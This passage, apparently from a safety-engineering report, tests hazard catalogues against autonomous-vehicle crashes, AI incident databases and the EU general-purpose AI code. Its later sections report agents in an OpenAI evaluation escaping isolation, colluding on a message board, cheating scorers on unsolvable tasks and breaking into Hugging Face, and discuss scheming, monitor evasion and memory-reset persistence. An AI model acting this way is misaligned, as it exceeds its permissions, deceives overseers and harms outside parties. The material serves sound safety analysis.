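| Contributing factor | Bosch's list | Siemens's list |
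| --- | --- | --- |
| The software did not consider that the Nissan might hit the woman | None | Doubtful: unreliability in corner cases |
| The software lost track of her after the Nissan hit her | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Unreliability in corner cases |
| The command to brake came late | Doubtful: safety-agnostic performance evaluation | None |
| The software took the collision for a side impact and did not recognise her legs, which a camera could see | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Unreliability in corner cases |
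| The taxi moved off without waiting for a person's approval | None | Inappropriate degree of automation |
| Word of the dragging did not reach Cruise's crisis team until the next morning | None | None |

The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure, and Koopman himself concludes that developers have to account for functional insufficiencies, the idea behind Bosch's list. He also describes the taxi's prediction of the woman's position as brittle, meaning that the software ignored several warning signs. Bosch's list uses "brittleness" in a different sense, so the shared word alone doesn't justify matching the two.

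The misdiagnosis has another cause that neither list covers well. The woman was so close to the taxi that the vehicle's body hid much of her from the lidar. The Siemens entry on hardware covers computing power, not blind spots. Better training can't recover what a sensor never measured, though it might have helped the system recognize the legs in the camera image.

"Inappropriate degree of automation" fits this accident better than the one at Tempe. The entry is meant to make developers examine decisions such as whether a car may move by itself after hitting something. Koopman thinks the taxi should at least have needed permission from the remote staff before moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

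### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented Waymo's self-driving taxis passing such a bus 19 times. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that one passed while a student was still in the road. Nobody had been hurt, and independent analyses support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer overall than human drivers. Waymo still announced a recall, in the form of a software update for more than 3,000 vehicles.

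According to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A car could stop correctly for a bus, determine that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the road. Stopping for a bus and keeping out of its way are both reasonable rules, but the second wrongly overrode the first, so the failure had little to do with perception.

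Other violations had different explanations. In the case that first caught the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible (quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*). On 12 January 2026, after the update, a car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to federal investigators' preliminary findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

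Neither list has an entry that clearly matches the conflict between rules. Bosch's misalignment entry comes closest, because Waymo did not intend its cars to pass stopped buses, but Bosch's list covers only perception. The Siemens entry on planning performance requirements calls for metrics that reflect what the system is supposed to do, but a team could satisfy it with an excellent metric for detecting buses and never notice the conflict.

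The hidden lights are also a poor match. If no sensor could detect the signals, the network made no mistake, but that doesn't explain why the car drove around a school bus whose signals it couldn't detect. The remote worker's wrong answer matches nothing on Bosch's list. Schnitzer and colleagues' entry "Inappropriate degree of automation" fits only if it also covers relying too much on a person, but their description is about the dangers of a high degree of automation. A team following that description literally might have added a remote worker as the remedy.

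All these matches are provisional, because the violations continued. Waymo said it believed that its updates by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). By late January, however, Austin had counted 23 violations and Atlanta nine (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). NHTSA later opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after the fix, and the regulator still had to identify their causes (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026 (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

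Abrecht and colleagues point out that one wrong output from a network can have several sources, and the same is true of the whole car. A car can pass a bus because a sign is hidden, because rules conflict or because a person makes a mistake, and a software update that resolves the conflict does not prevent the person's mistake.

### What each list catches

Bosch's list covers the perception failures fairly well. It includes the flickering classifications at Tempe and the failure to track and recognise the pedestrian in San Francisco, and it may include the failure to recognise a woman with a bicycle as a pedestrian. It leaves out almost everything that happened after the perception system had produced an output: the discarded positions, the delayed braking, the decision to pull over and the rule about priority vehicles. It also omits inattentive operators, mistakes by remote workers and companies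 without a safety plan.

The Siemens list covers much the same perception failures, but less precisely. Its main advantage is the entry on automation, which covers the most harmful decision in the San Francisco case and touches on the operator's role at Tempe. Otherwise it has the same gaps in planning and organisation. It calls for documentation of development decisions, but Uber could have documented its decision to remove the second operator and still gone ahead with it.

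Some of the gaps in the two lists were very serious. If Volvo's simulations are roughly right, leaving the car's factory automatic braking on would probably have saved the woman killed in Tempe, even if every perception failure had still occurred. No entry on either list would have led an engineer to check whether that braking was on.

### Whose job the missing causes are

The usual reply is that such causes belong to the hazard analysis of the whole system. This is largely fair for Bosch's perception list. An analyst using STPA would ask when a command to brake might come too late, and could hardly overlook a one-second delay that the company itself had built in. The analyst would also ask when it is unsafe to drive on, and could easily identify the case of a bus with its stop arm out. The reply is less fair for the Siemens list, because that list has a wider scope.

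At Tempe, though, risk management was missing. A team without a safety department could have worked through every entry in Bosch's list and still left one distracted person supervising a car that would not brake.

Dividing the work this way also leaves a gap between perception and braking, where two decisions can each look defensible until somebody considers them together. Uber delayed braking because its perception software might raise false alarms, so the braking software compensated for a weakness in perception. The perception engineers could consider the false alarms dealt with, and the people responsible for braking could accept the delay as a consequence of imperfect perception.

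The perception team could reduce this risk by describing the errors that remain after it has addressed each concern. At Uber, it would have been useful to write "The class of an object may change several times within three seconds." A reader who knew how the tracking software worked would have asked what happened to the object's past positions when the class changed.

### Fitting an entry after the event

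A matching entry is easy to find once one knows what happened. "Unreliability in corner cases" is the easiest to match, since serious accidents are rare and nearly all involve something unusual. If this entry counts as a match every time, the list will seem to cover accidents it would not have helped prevent.

A stricter rule is to count a match only if the entry would have led an engineer to a specific test before the accident, and the car would have failed that test. The brittleness entry probably meets this rule for the Tempe accident. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and an engineer could have replayed recordings from the road and counted how often an object's class changed. The automation entry meets the rule for the San Francisco accident, because asking what the car may do by itself after a collision leads fairly directly to the pull-over routine.

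The entries on rare cases do much worse. An engineer who follows them would know to test unusual situations, but not that one of them should be a woman whom another car has just hit. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing how hard the woman in the accident was to track. Staff who saw the situation that way after the accident are unlikely to have planned a test for it beforehand. Bosch's misalignment entry also fails for Waymo. A good test would have been to park a school bus with its lights flashing and check that the car stays stopped, but an engineer would get that idea from traffic law, not from the list.

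Researchers could also test how easily each catalogue entry fits a cause by asking engineers to match entries to a mix of real and invented accident causes, without telling them which are which. If engineers match an entry to invented causes as often as to real ones, the entry is too broad to count as evidence of coverage.

The NTSB published its report on Tempe in 2019, before either company had published a list, so the compilers could have known about the accident. Bosch's revised list came out as a preprint in September 2023 and the Siemens list in October, the month of the San Francisco collision. The school bus violations came after both lists, so they are the fairest test of whether the lists anticipate new problems, and the lists do worst on them.

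The comparison is also biased towards missing relevant concerns. The NTSB describes second by second what the classifier at Tempe did, but not its training data. If wrong labels or unrepresentative data contributed to the crash, the catalogue entries on them would still go unmatched because nobody recorded the evidence.

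## Checking coverage with incident databases

Three well-documented cases can reveal gaps in a list of safety concerns, but estimating how common such gaps are takes many incidents and a fixed procedure for comparing each one with the list. Public databases now describe more than a thousand AI incidents, mostly from news reports, but they seldom include the technical causes needed for this comparison.

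### The procedure

A coverage test has five steps:

1. Researchers choose a sample of incidents by a rule that has nothing to do with the list, ideally at random.
2. They write down the AI-related causes of each incident before they look at the list.
3. Two people, working separately, match each cause to an entry or mark it as unmatched.
4. They measure how often they agreed, then settle their differences.
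5. They count the incidents with a cause that fits no entry.

Coverage is then

*C* = *m* / *n*,

where *n* is the number of incidents with at least one known AI-related cause, and *m* is the number of those in which every such cause matches an entry.

Requiring every cause of an incident to match an entry is a strict rule. Under it, Bosch's list would not cover the Tempe crash, because the tracking software discarded the woman's earlier positions and no entry fits that. If one matching cause were enough, the list would cover the crash, because an entry fits the changing classifications. Either rule is defensible, but a coverage figure means little unless the researchers say which one they used.

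Excluding incidents with unknown causes from *n* can hide a lot of uncertainty about coverage. Suppose researchers sample 200 incidents, can't determine the causes of 60, and match 126 of the other 140. Coverage is 90%, but for the whole sample it would be 63% if none of the 60 matched and 93% if all of them did.

Coverage also depends on what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) asks whether a failure that keeps recurring is one incident or many. Austin, for example, counted 23 cases of Waymo taxis passing stopped school buses. Suppose a database contains these cases and 77 other incidents, and a list covers only the other 77. Its coverage is 99% if the bus violations count as one incident and 77% if they count as 23.

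### Do the coders agree?

Two coders can agree most of the time just because both usually give the commonest answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of incidents on which the coders agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder gives each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

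Suppose two coders judge 100 incidents. Both find a match for 85, neither finds one for five, and they disagree about ten, five in each direction. They agree on 90%, but each finds a match 90% of the time, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, by chance. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Both coders would report 90% coverage, yet of the 15 incidents that at least one of them considers uncovered, they agree on only five. This is a problem because the uncovered incidents are the ones that could improve the list.

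Projects differ in how many incidents they classify twice. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, which describes an early scheme for classifying harm, two annotators classify every incident independently. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, researchers calculated agreement on a random sample of 150 before settling their differences.

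Coders can agree closely on technical causes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 incidents in services that run AI models. Engineers sorted them into four kinds of root cause, such as infrastructure failures and model configuration failures. A second round of labelling on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. But engineers choosing among four categories probably had a much easier task than coders matching a newspaper story to one of 24 entries.

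### A survey of 240 incidents

May, Krüger and Leich (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed incidents from 2014 to 2023 that put safety or security at risk. May downloaded about 2,400 entries in January 2024 from four public collections: the AIAAIC repository, the AI Incident Database, Where in the World is AI? and the AI Vulnerability Database. May removed entries that fell outside the period, had no surviving reports, described a worry instead of an event, or had nothing to do with safety or security. That left 648 entries, or 442 without duplicates. After a closer reading, the team discarded another 202 because their link to safety and security was too weak. Of the final 240 incidents, 183 came from AIAAIC.

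For each incident, May recorded the domain, the technology, the harm and the origin. The origin is either misbehaviour, where the system did something unintended, or misuse, where somebody used it wrongly.

| Risk to | Incidents | Misbehaviour | Misuse | Serious consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 132 | 123 | 9 | 91 |
| Security | 62 | 31 | 31 | 37 |
| Both | 46 | 25 | 21 | 32 |
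| Total | 240 | 179 | 61 | 160 |

The automotive domain accounts for 76 of the 132 safety incidents, and 50 involve Tesla's driver assistance. People died in 30 of the safety incidents and were injured in 26.

This sample would suit a coverage test fairly well, but the coding isn't specific enough about causes. If a car hits a pedestrian, the label "misbehaviour" doesn't show whether wrong training labels, drift or the braking software was responsible. May and colleagues also recorded the risks involved, and assigned "accuracy and reliability" to 104 of the 132 safety incidents. That category fits almost any failure, so it doesn't help to separate one cause from another. May did the final coding alone, so the survey has no figure for agreement between coders. The team published the coded incidents, so other researchers could add causes where they can find them.

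### The AI Incident Database and its failure scheme

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of harms and near misses, began in November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that it held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, describes it as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports.

The database classifies technical causes with a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for cases where outsiders don't know exactly what went wrong. An annotator starts with the system's goal, such as translation, which the reports nearly always make clear. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, and what experts know about similar systems, to infer which technology the system probably used.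 Finally, the annotator infers the technical failure in the same way.

Each label has a confidence level. "Known" means the failure almost certainly contributed to the incident, and "potential" means it probably did. Annotators can attach the passage that supports a label and explain their reasoning, so that others can check the label. In the first 41 incidents, annotators assigned an average of 3.78 technical failures per incident, and 51% of all labels were "potential".

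The table shows the five most common known failures in *GMF*, the AI Incident Database's current page on the scheme. The last column comes from comparing the failure names with the Bosch and Siemens lists. Neither the database nor the two companies made these matches.

| Known technical failure | Incidents | Nearest entries on the two lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalization failure | 68 | Several on each list |
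| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | None that clearly fits |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Incomprehensibility; lack of explainability |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Susceptibility to data biases; discriminative data bias |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | None |

If generalization failure counts as a match, 149 of these 232 labels match (64%). But in Bosch's causal chain, poor generalization results from a safety concern, and the label doesn't identify which one. If generalization failure is excluded, only 81 labels match (35%), so this one broad label changes the result by almost 30 percentage points. Neither percentage measures coverage, since one incident can have several labels and the page shows only the most common failures.

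Problems in the training data, which are central to both lists, seem harder to establish. "Limited dataset" is the most common "potential" failure, with 26 incidents, but it isn't among the five most common known failures.

The scheme can't be used to test its own completeness, because annotators are allowed to create a new label whenever none fits. They also infer causes partly from similar earlier incidents, so a new kind of cause could easily end up under an old label. Researchers testing the Bosch list on these incidents would do better to use the original reports.

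### Georgetown's six mechanisms of harm

Mia Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) closely studied more than 200 incidents in the database and derived six mechanisms by which AI leads to harm. Three are intentional: somebody designs a harmful system, misuses an ordinary one, or attacks one. The other three are unintentional: the AI fails, the people supervising it fail, or a system that works as intended does harm in the setting where it is deployed.

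Hoffmann then sorted a random sample of 200 incidents by mechanism, allowing more than one for each. AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and biased output, contributed to 89 of them, or 45%. Given the sample size, the share in the whole database is probably between 38% and 51%. A list that covered every AI failure but nothing else would therefore miss roughly half of the incidents.

Some of the remaining incidents would fit poorly even in the wider Siemens list. In one case, software checked recordings of an English test taken by British visa applicants for signs of cheating, and flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree to invalidate a result, but reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas as a result. The entry on an inappropriate degree of automation fits only loosely, because the process already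 included human reviewers. In Chicago, a gunfire detection system led to about 70 police dispatches a day, and officers took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number. Neither list has an entry for a system that diverts resources from something more important.

The study is closer to a coverage test than the 240-incident survey is, because Hoffmann drew the sample at random and checked the categories against it. But it uses the single category "AI failure" where Bosch lists fourteen concerns, and it gives no figure for agreement between coders. In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann couldn't determine from the reports whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one, which is a much simpler question than why a network overlooked a cyclist.

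### Coverage figures for other lists

Nobody appears to have published a coverage figure for the Bosch or Siemens list. The nearest results concern lists of business and security threats.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) reports that all 133 incidents sampled from the AI Incident Database fitted one of its nine domains, which include poisoning, biases and drift. But 81 of them went under "misuse" and 36 under "unreliable outputs", together 88% of the sample, and categories this broad would cover almost any incident. Any wrong answer from a system counts as an unreliable output, which is what a safety concern is supposed to explain.

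The test also has methodological weaknesses. Huwyler used the same database to help rank the threats within each domain, and does not mention a second coder. He dates the sample to 2019–2025 in one place and to May–November 2025 in another, and is also inconsistent about which category is most common.

A much larger comparison found lower coverage. OWASP, a community of security practitioners, publishes a ranked list of the ten main security risks in software built on large language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared 20 candidate entries for the list with 6,639 incidents. Three language models classified each incident, and 2,394 incidents fitted no entry, so coverage was 64%.

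Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the work on the list, don't consider this a fault in it. Their searches of vulnerability databases for words such as "AI" also returned software without a language model, and one of their sources covers AI harms of every kind, including biased hiring tools. This is a fair defence, but it means the 64% depends as much on how they collected the incidents as on the list.

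Their work shows how a coder can inflate coverage. They tested a separate classifier that never answers "out of scope", although about 38% of the 1,200 incidents in a human-checked set belong there. Anyone who relied on it would report 100% coverage, when the true figure was 62%. A newer model recognised 49% of the out-of-scope incidents. If it never marked an in-scope incident as out of scope, it would leave about 19% of all the incidents unmatched, and coverage would still appear to be 81%. Human coders who expect every incident to fit somewhere could make the same error.

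A match can also be wrong. When the three models assigned an incident to "vector and embedding weaknesses", a category about the numerical form in which some systems store text, the assignment was correct only 13% of the time.

### If all 240 incidents matched

Suppose somebody established the causes of all 240 incidents in May and colleagues' survey and matched every one to a catalogue. Coverage of the sample would be 100%, but the catalogue could still miss other incidents of the same kind. If it misses a share *p* of such incidents, the chance that a random sample of 240 contains none of the missed ones is (1 − *p*)²⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.25%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives the same result. After *n* cases without an exception, the rate of exceptions is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, and 3/240 is 1.25%.

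The rule assumes that the incidents are independent, that they are a random sample of the incidents of interest, and that the coders recognise every gap. None of these assumptions is safe here. If the 50 Tesla incidents all had the same cause, they would provide little more evidence than one incident. Counting them as one leaves 191 incidents and raises the limit to 1.6%. If the coders also recognised only half of the uncovered incidents, the limit would double to about 3.1%.

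For a driverless train, the most relevant group is probably the 12 safety incidents in transport and logistics. Even if all 12 matched concerns in the catalogue, it could still miss up to 22% of such incidents. An engineer who quoted the 1.25% in a train's assurance case would be relying mainly on incidents involving cars.

The limit also treats all incidents alike. A catalogue that missed only 1% of incidents could still be missing the ones that kill people.

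### What the databases leave out

Press reports describe what happened to people, but the technical cause may take years to emerge. Hoffmann gives the example of an algorithm in Arkansas that decided how many hours of home care disabled people received. It cut many people's hours drastically although their needs had not changed. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software, which mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. Until then, someone coding the incident for a database could have recorded only that people had lost care.

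Journalists also prefer attention-grabbing failures, so Hoffmann expects the database to contain too many of them and too few incidents in which a working system quietly does harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's site reports a classification of the whole database by language models, in which systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. The share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. A random sample drawn today would therefore contain many faked videos and voices, which have little to do with a detector on a train.

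Many of the failures that engineers most want to know about leave no public trace. If a car's network fails to detect a pedestrian and the driver brakes, there is no news story. If a power-grid network misses a damaged line and a fire starts, reporters may write about the fire without learning that a network was involved. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that reporting to the main databases is voluntary and that companies lack incentives to disclose incidents.

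Other entries don't belong in the sample. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) points to an AIAAIC entry about smog from a data centre's gas turbines. No AI application caused the smog, so counting it as an unmatched incident would make a catalogue's coverage look worse than it is.

Other dangers are missing from incident databases because they are new. The security experts surveyed for the OWASP list put persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what an AI system remembers between sessions, among the top five risks. Lambros and Wilson found almost no incidents of it and attribute this to its being new.

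These biases make incidents more useful for finding gaps in a catalogue than for removing entries from it. If no incident matches "incorrect data labels", this may only mean that no journalist saw the labels. Huwyler likewise suspects that biases and drift are rare in the 133 incidents because companies seldom disclose such failures.

### Reports that would name the cause

Pittaras and McGregor point out that aviation has long required incident reports that include an analysis. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* lists China, the European Union, Brazil and Canada as having enacted or proposed guidelines for mandatory AI incident reporting. Hoffmann wants such reports to include detailed information about the AI system involved.

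The value of a reporting duty for a coverage test depends on what information it requires about causes. A notice that a detector failed and somebody was hurt adds an incident to the database but leaves *n* unchanged, because the cause is still unknown. A useful report would identify the software version, which existing databases usually omit, and give the system's outputs in the seconds before the accident. It would also describe how the investigators tested their explanation and what they knew about the training data, which even the NTSB's detailed report on Tempe leaves out.

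Until more such reports exist, researchers could start with incidents that an authority has examined. In May and colleagues' survey, 55 of the safety incidents led to regulatory investigations. If the investigators established the causes and all 55 matched a catalogue, the uncovered share could still be as high as 5%. That limit is weaker than 1.25%, but it would be based on investigated causes.

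## General-purpose models: the EU code's risk list and the agent incidents of 2026

The engineers of a driverless train know what its detector has to do and on which lines. Nobody can write down an operational design domain in advance for a general-purpose AI model, because users may ask the same model to draft a letter, look for flaws in a program or plan an experiment. The European Union nevertheless has something like a catalogue for such models, in the safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. A year later, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) attacked the company Hugging Face during a test at OpenAI, and this incident is a good case for testing the EU's list.

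### Four risks and 37 sources

Independent experts wrote the chapter for the providers of the most advanced models, and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. It deals with "systemic risks", which are specific to the capabilities of such models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text, has two lists in its first appendix that matter here. One names four risks that every provider has to assess:

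- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier or more damaging.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

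The other list contains 37 possible sources of these and other systemic risks.

| Group | Entries | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities: what the model can do | 14 | Offensive cyber capabilities; operating autonomously; evading human oversight |
| Propensities: what it tends to do | 10 | Misalignment with human intent; discriminatory bias; "colluding" with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other sources: what its setting allows | 13 | Access to tools; level of human oversight; lack of infrastructure security |

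The four risks are roughly on the level of hazards, and the 37 sources are closer to safety concerns. Some sources, such as bias and a lack of explainability, would be familiar to the engineers at Bosch and Siemens. The capabilities are different because Bosch's causal chain starts with something a neural network does badly, whereas a model that is good at finding security flaws is doing what its developers wanted. The developers can't simply train the skill away, because people who defend computer networks need it too.

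### From the list to the Model Report

The chapter sets out a full assessment in several steps. The hospital example and its numbers are invented.

1. **Identify the risks.** The provider includes the four specified risks. It also compiles a list of other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and uses the sources to work out which of them its model could cause.
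2. **Write scenarios.** For each risk, the provider describes how it could come about. For example, a small criminal group might use the model to break into a hospital's network.
3. **Evaluate the model and estimate the risk.** Testers could let the model attack copies of hospital networks. They have to be at least as good as the criminals at getting the model to perform, and where appropriate they use a version with few safety measures, so that refusals don't hide its abilities. The provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or words.
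4. **Decide.** The provider defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. Suppose a tier begins at half of the test networks. The model breaks into 35%, but the testers think better prompting could add ten percentage points and new tools another ten. That makes 55%, so the provider should treat the tier as reached and add the safety measures it has planned for it.
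5. **Report.** The provider sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report includes the evaluation results, random samples of inputs and outputs, and a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable.

The justification is much like an assurance case. The provider has to state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which amounts to naming defeaters in advance, and has to update the report if one of them occurs.

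The thresholds have the same weakness as those for the train's track detector, because the developers choose them. The provider in the example could have started the tier at 80% of the networks if it had found a way to justify that figure.

### Risks that are not on the list

The chapter leaves its lists open and calls the sources non-exhaustive. Providers also have to draw on examples well beyond the four specified risks, such as risks to the environment, economic security and democratic processes. Their evaluations have to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. After release, they monitor the model and take account of incidents and near misses. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that data on how people actually use a model can feed into the risk assessment.

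The chairs who led the drafting also wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly and to make emergency updates in very rare cases. They gave every two years as an example, which is a long interval for a technology that changes this quickly.

A provider must assess loss of control, but it assesses an unlisted risk only if it thinks of the risk and judges it to be systemic. Ordinary malfunctions may not qualify. A model that makes arithmetic mistakes in thousands of tax returns causes real harm, but that harm hardly comes from capabilities that only the most advanced models have.

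### Legal status in late 2026

The code is voluntary, as CSET explains, but the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, whether or not they have signed. Signing gives them a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that by the end of July 2026 OpenAI had set out how its safety work aligns with the code.

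The obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for older models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concern safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, but receiving a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

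Checking the answers will take expertise, and the AI Office has few people to do it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs had called for 100 in the Commission's AI safety unit.

### Starting from hazards instead

A provider could also start from its own operations and ask how they might cause harm. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tries this with STPA, the method for finding unsafe control actions in a whole system. Mylius found no systematic method for identifying hazards in the published safety frameworks of frontier AI companies, which mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts.

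The example is an agent that does research inside an AI company and might send secret code to outsiders. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. Mylius maps who or what controls what, including the developers, a weaker AI model that monitors the agent, a human auditor and the software that connects them. The analysis then looks for ways in which each control action could become unsafe, and follows four of these further:

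- The developers are slow to shut the agent down after it tries to send out data.
- A reset of the agent's memory doesn't work.
- The auditor judges a malicious piece of work to be trustworthy.
- The agent stores information in files, so that it survives a memory reset.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured discussion may miss, and suggests using it alongside capability thresholds and evaluations. This seems right, because testing the model alone would not reveal a slow shutdown or a careless auditor.

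However, the demonstration follows only one of six losses and one of 18 hazards, and covers only the time after deployment. All six are losses to the company, so harm to outsiders appears only indirectly, for instance as a fine. The 18 hazards come from a threat model that Mylius assumes already exists. Even this analysis therefore starts from a list, and the demonstration doesn't show how anyone would notice a hazard missing from it.

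### A safety case without published hazards

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers don't share:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is operating.
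2. Evaluations show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

Six outside reviewers examined the argument for about a day a week over three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the argument's clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish it. The reviewers' most basic criticism is that DeepMind published no documents with the case on the work that should come before it: identifying hazards, estimating the risks and deriving safety requirements. The reviewers had no access to internal files, so these documents may exist, but without them an outsider can't tell which hazards the case should cover or how strong its evidence needs to be.

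Other gaps make this worse. The case doesn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The case also doesn't specify whether "the model" includes its tools and memory. It applies to "internal deployment", which could mean use by one research team or by all of Google's about 185,000 employees. The reviewers used the car industry's criteria of severity, exposure and controllability to estimate for themselves how critical the system is, and concluded that the case needs very rigorous evidence.

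They also looked for routes to severe harm that don't require the abilities in step 1. One example is the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Another is a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which cost over $460 million, though that is below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold. Both were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to hide its purpose. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change can do enormous damage if it passes ordinary checks, so a model probably wouldn't need the stealth of the best human saboteurs.

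A longer list of safety concerns would not have fixed this, because DeepMind had published evidence without the hazards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models, running as agents, could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the attack.

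Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

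Some of the tasks unintentionally had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents tried to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI says their main motive was to find solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Much of the effort was pointless because the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't make.

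OpenAI had already seen warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it didn't know how significant the earlier observations were. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed the evaluations, and the agents soon found new ways around the restrictions.

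The table compares these causes with the code's 37 sources and the 24 entries on the Siemens list. Neither the investigators, the code's drafters nor Siemens made these matches, and some are debatable.

| Contributing factor | Code's list of sources | Siemens's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training had reinforced cheating | Misalignment with human intent | Doubtful: inadequate planning of performance requirements |
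| Some evaluation tasks had no solution | None | Doubtful: incorrect data labels |
| Agents took greater risks instead of giving up | "Goal-pursuing" | None |
| Agents communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals | "Colluding" with other AI systems | None |
| Agents could find and exploit unknown security flaws | Offensive cyber capabilities | None |
| The isolation had gaps | Lack of appropriate infrastructure security | None |
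| OpenAI didn't apply its usual safeguards and monitoring | Doubtful: level of human oversight | Doubtful: inappropriate degree of automation |
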